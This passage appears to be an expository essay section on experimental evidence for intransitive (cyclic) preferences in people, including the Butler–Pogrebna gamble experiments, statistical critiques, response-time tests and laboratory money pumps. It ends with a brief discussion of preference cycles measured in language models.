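People might choose between two gambles by imagining one outcome of each and taking the gamble with the better outcome, rather than working out which is more likely to win. Rubinstein and Segal study this procedure, assuming that the person imagines new outcomes for every comparison.

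With the three dice, the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 5/9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 20/81. The opposite cycle has probability 4/9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/81, so the chance of a cycle in either direction is 8/27, or 29.6%. Rubinstein and Segal prove that this is the highest chance possible for three gambles if no two of them share a possible prize. Three gambles with the same distribution of prizes give 25%, the same as if a coin flip decided each preference.

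Even a little memory makes cycles less likely. If the person remembers the outcome imagined in the last comparison but not the one before, the chance of a cycle is at most 25%, and it falls to 8.3% if the three gambles have the same continuous distribution of prizes. A helper who chooses the order of the comparisons can reduce the chance further. If each gamble has only two possible prizes, the helper can keep it to 6.25% or less by fixing the order in advance. The helper can prevent cycles altogether by choosing each comparison after learning what the person has imagined so far. An exploiter with the same control over the order would try to make cycles more likely.

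The procedure contains no ranking, yet even in the worst case it gives a consistent order for three gambles about 70% of the time. Rubinstein and Segal conclude that a low rate of cycles doesn't prove that people have transitive preferences and make occasional mistakes. But with many similar gambles, the procedure is equivalent to flipping coins, and the person is almost certain to have a cycle.

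### Gambles built to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna looked for cycles in the choices of 100 undergraduates at the University of Warwick. They designed eleven sets of three gambles, including one control set of a kind often used in earlier experiments. For each set, every student chose between the gambles in each pair and ranked all three. After a different task, the students answered all the questions again in a new order. Each student then drew one of their 100 questions at random and played their chosen gamble for real money.

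The most successful set had three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes:

- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10, £10 or £10
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

Y was chosen over X in 71.5% of choices, Z over Y in 64.5%, and X over Z in 73%. The most common pattern was the cycle Y ≻ X ≻ Z ≻ Y. Preferring the likely winner in each pair would produce the opposite cycle, since X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine. Average prizes, which are £11 for X, £10 for Y and £12.33 for Z, don't explain the pattern either. The students seem to have chosen Y over X for its certainty, Z over Y for its large prize, and X over Z for its better odds.

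Each student answered every question twice, so we can compare the results with coin flips in three ways.

| | Coin flips | Ten designed sets | X, Y and Z above | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that form a cycle | 25% | 26.5% | 59.5% | 6% |
| Students who repeated all three answers | 12.5% | 36.6% | 31% | 52% |
| Cycles among the repeated answers | 25% | 32% | 84% | 2% |

On the ten designed sets, the students had about as many cycles as coin flips would produce, but they weren't answering at random. When asked again, they gave the same three answers about three times as often as they would have by chance, and they repeated cycles at least as consistently as rankings. The 51 most consistent students averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, while the other 49 averaged 4.6. If random mistakes caused most of the cycles, we would expect the less consistent students to have more.

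Small changes to the prizes cut the share of cycles from 59.5% to 21%. Butler and Pogrebna designed another set in which they raised the lowest prize in X to £5, lowered the two small prizes in Z to £3, and raised Z's large prize to £30. In the earlier set, the riskiest gamble had a better worst prize than X, and they suspected that this was one of the main causes of cycles.

They tested their results against a rate of 5%, the most that other researchers had suggested intransitive preferences could account for. This benchmark was too low for such noisy choices, since the students gave the same answer to a repeated question only 68% of the time. Someone with a fixed ranking who made independent errors would need an error rate of about 20% to match that, and would form a cycle of three about 16% of the time. Two of the designed sets produced cycles in only 18% of cases, so mistakes could explain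 most of those cycles.

Mistakes are a much less convincing explanation for the set with 59.5%. Several models of transitive but noisy choice have an upper limit on cycles:

- A fixed ranking with the same error rate for every pair gives at most 25%.
- A fixed ranking with a separate error rate for each pair gives at most 50%, as long as no error rate is above one half.
- A ranking drawn afresh for every comparison gives at most 33.3%.

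The last limit comes from Rubinstein and Segal. Butler and Pogrebna give it as 8/27, but that limit covers cycles in only one direction. The gap between 59.5% and 50% isn't large for an experiment with 100 students. But 31 students repeated all three answers, and 26 of them had a cycle, which is hard to explain by independent errors.

The students also ranked all three gambles together. Y came first in 48.5% of these rankings, although students had preferred it to Z in only 35.5% of their answers when comparing the two as a pair. Of the 129 answers that preferred Z to Y as a pair, 97 changed when X was also on offer. Levy suggested that Mr S. might do the same with his three contracts. An exploiter could still try the pump by offering the students two gambles at a time, but the students might still be able to choose when they saw all three.

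We don't know how much the exploiter could charge. Butler and Pogrebna asked students whether each preference was slight or strong, but they don't report the answers, and they didn't ask any student to pay for a swap.

In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (2020), the psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected to the original paper's statistical tests. He preferred a model in which each person has a true pattern of preferences, which may contain a cycle, and a separate error rate for each pair of gambles. The error rates are estimated from how often people change their answers to the same question. Using this model, he found a statistically significant share of real cycles in four of the eleven sets. Butler replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* (2020) that the new analysis generally supported the original evidence. The two sides therefore disagree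 more about the method than about whether some students had cyclic preferences.

### A person of several minds

Most earlier evidence for cycles was weaker. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that people made cyclic choices among five gambles. He tested eight people, selected from 18 volunteers because they seemed likely to be inconsistent. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985 and found that only one of the violations was statistically significant.

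Tversky had used a test called weak stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, they should also choose A over C at least half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, argue that this test confuses intransitive preferences with changing ones. Suppose one person has three equally common moods, and ranks the options as Ann does in the first, as Bob does in the second, and as Cara does in the third. That person fails the test because they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two times in three each, even though their preferences are transitive in every mood.

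A different test checks whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of rankings. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under any mixture the rates at which the person makes these three choices add up to at most 2. For up to five options, a set of rates fits some mixture of rankings exactly when every triple meets this limit both for this cycle and for its reverse.

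For the person with three moods, the rates add up to exactly 2, which is the limit. Among the students, the rates for Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z add up to 2.09, so no mixture of rankings fits them exactly. The excess is small, though, and Butler and Pogrebna note that some transitive models of choice can also exceed the limit.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied both tests to 18 people, each of whom made repeated choices from three sets of five gambles, giving 54 datasets. In 34 of these the observed rates satisfied both tests perfectly, and in another 15 the departures were small enough to be sampling error. If the choice rates were random numbers between 0 and 1, only 2.88% of datasets would satisfy both tests, or one or two out of 54. In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that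 there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.

The tests can show that a person's choices could come from rankings, but not that they do. Someone who flips a coin for every choice has a rate of 50% for every pair and passes easily. So does someone who has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A half the time and the opposite cycle the other half, and so never has a ranking. To tell these people apart, we need to know which answers occur together, which we can't learn from the rates for separate pairs.

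Regenwetter and colleagues also criticize the practice of calling people transitive if their choices contain no more cycles than coin flips would produce. This standard allows cycles in a quarter of cases with three options and in nearly all cases with a dozen. The coin-flip rate is useful for judging how much order there is in someone's choices, but staying below it doesn't show that their preferences are transitive.

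A person whose ranking keeps changing can also lose money. Suppose the person with three moods has a new mood each day and will pay a dollar for any swap to a preferred good. If the person holds C, the exploiter offers B every day until the person accepts, then A, then C again. Each offer succeeds on two days out of three, so a full round of swaps takes four and a half days on average and costs the person $3. The person never has cyclic preferences, and may be glad of each swap on the day. As with someone who moves to the coast and back, the payments alone don't show that anything is wrong with the preferences, but they do show that a person needs stable as well as transitive preferences to be safe from an exploiter who can wait.

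### Fast choices and slow ones

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) uses people's response times to separate real cycles from noise. Psychologists have long known that people choose faster and make fewer mistakes when two options differ more. If noise caused most cycles, we would therefore expect at least one slow choice in each.

The full test compares two options at every possible deadline. Suppose someone has chosen between X and Y many times. The researchers conclude that the person prefers X if, for every deadline, the person chose X at least as often as Y among the choices made before it, and more often for at least one deadline. This implies that the strength of preference favours X on average, whatever the shape of the noise. If the strengths came from utilities, even ones that varied from moment to moment, their averages would add up to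 zero round any loop, so they could not all favour the next option in a cycle.

The person with three moods shows how the test avoids a false alarm. In two moods this person slightly prefers A to B, ranking A one place above B. In the third they strongly prefer B, ranking B first and A last. They choose A two times in three, but their choices of B are faster. B is therefore ahead at the shortest deadlines, so the test doesn't attribute a preference for A to them.

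Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments with gambles that offered a single prize. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices among two overlapping sets of five gambles. In the other, 30 people each made 200 choices among five gambles while in a brain scanner.

| | 60 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Choices where the test could identify a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Loops where it could identify every preference | 21% | 54% |
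| Cycles among those loops, on average | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Range across people | 2% to 40% | 0% to 50% |

The researchers count loops of any length. If each choice were a coin flip, a loop of three gambles would form a cycle 25% of the time, a loop of four 12.5% and a loop of five about 6%. The average over all possible loops among five gambles would be about 14%. The observed rates are therefore similar to what coin flips would give, at least for gambles like these, which were close enough in value to make the choices difficult.

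Most of the cycles involved a series of small exchanges. For example, someone may repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then trade the better chance for the original, larger prize. The 2024 version of the paper distinguishes these cycles from the errors people make when they are nearly indifferent, because the test has already excluded preferences that noise could explain.

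Alós-Ferrer and colleagues claim that this evidence settles the debate. The evidence is stronger than that from choice rates alone, but it depends on the assumption that response times reflect strength of preference in the same way for both options in a pair. If someone reached for the larger prize quickly out of habit, and chose the safer gamble only after thinking, the test could wrongly count the habit as a preference. With only 20 repetitions of each choice in the smaller experiment, the observed times are also a rough guide to what the person would do in the long run.

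### Taking people's money

Some economists have run a money pump on people in the laboratory. They used preference reversals, in which someone chooses a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but puts a higher price on the unlikely one. Suppose a subject values a ticket for the large prize at $6 and a ticket for the small prize at $4, but prefers the small-prize ticket when choosing between them. The experimenter sells the subject the large-prize ticket for $6, exchanges it for the small-prize ticket, and buys that ticket back for $4, leaving the subject $2 poorer and without a ticket.

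In 1985 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien tried a money pump on people who had shown preference reversals. The sums at stake in the reversals shrank, but the reversals did not disappear. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran a simpler version in 1990 and found that about three transactions were enough to end them. Their subjects could see what each round had cost them and change their answers.

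These results support the view of Schick and others that people stop trading once they see where the trades lead. But a subject who stops may have learned to set prices more carefully without changing any preference between the tickets. The experimenters also made the pump unusually easy to notice by trading the same tickets in quick succession. Someone who made the same trades months apart, with different dealers, would have less chance to learn. The households in the previous section showed inconsistencies over two years of shopping, although nobody was deliberately exploiting them.

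### Language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. More capable models had fewer cycles, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% if the choices were made by coin flips. By this measure, the models' choices were far more consistent than the students', but the comparison favours the models. The students' gambles were designed to produce cycles, whereas the outcomes on a broad list differ in obvious ways.

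Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a 1% rate would still leave around 207,000 cycles. A model with a fixed ranking that misjudged each pair independently 1% of the time would produce about that many. If the cycles instead come mostly from outcomes that the model values almost equally, an exploiter could charge very little for each swap. We can't tell from the experiment which is the case, since it measured stated choices and the models had nothing to trade. A forced choice also turns indifference into a preference, so some of the cycles may consist of ties.
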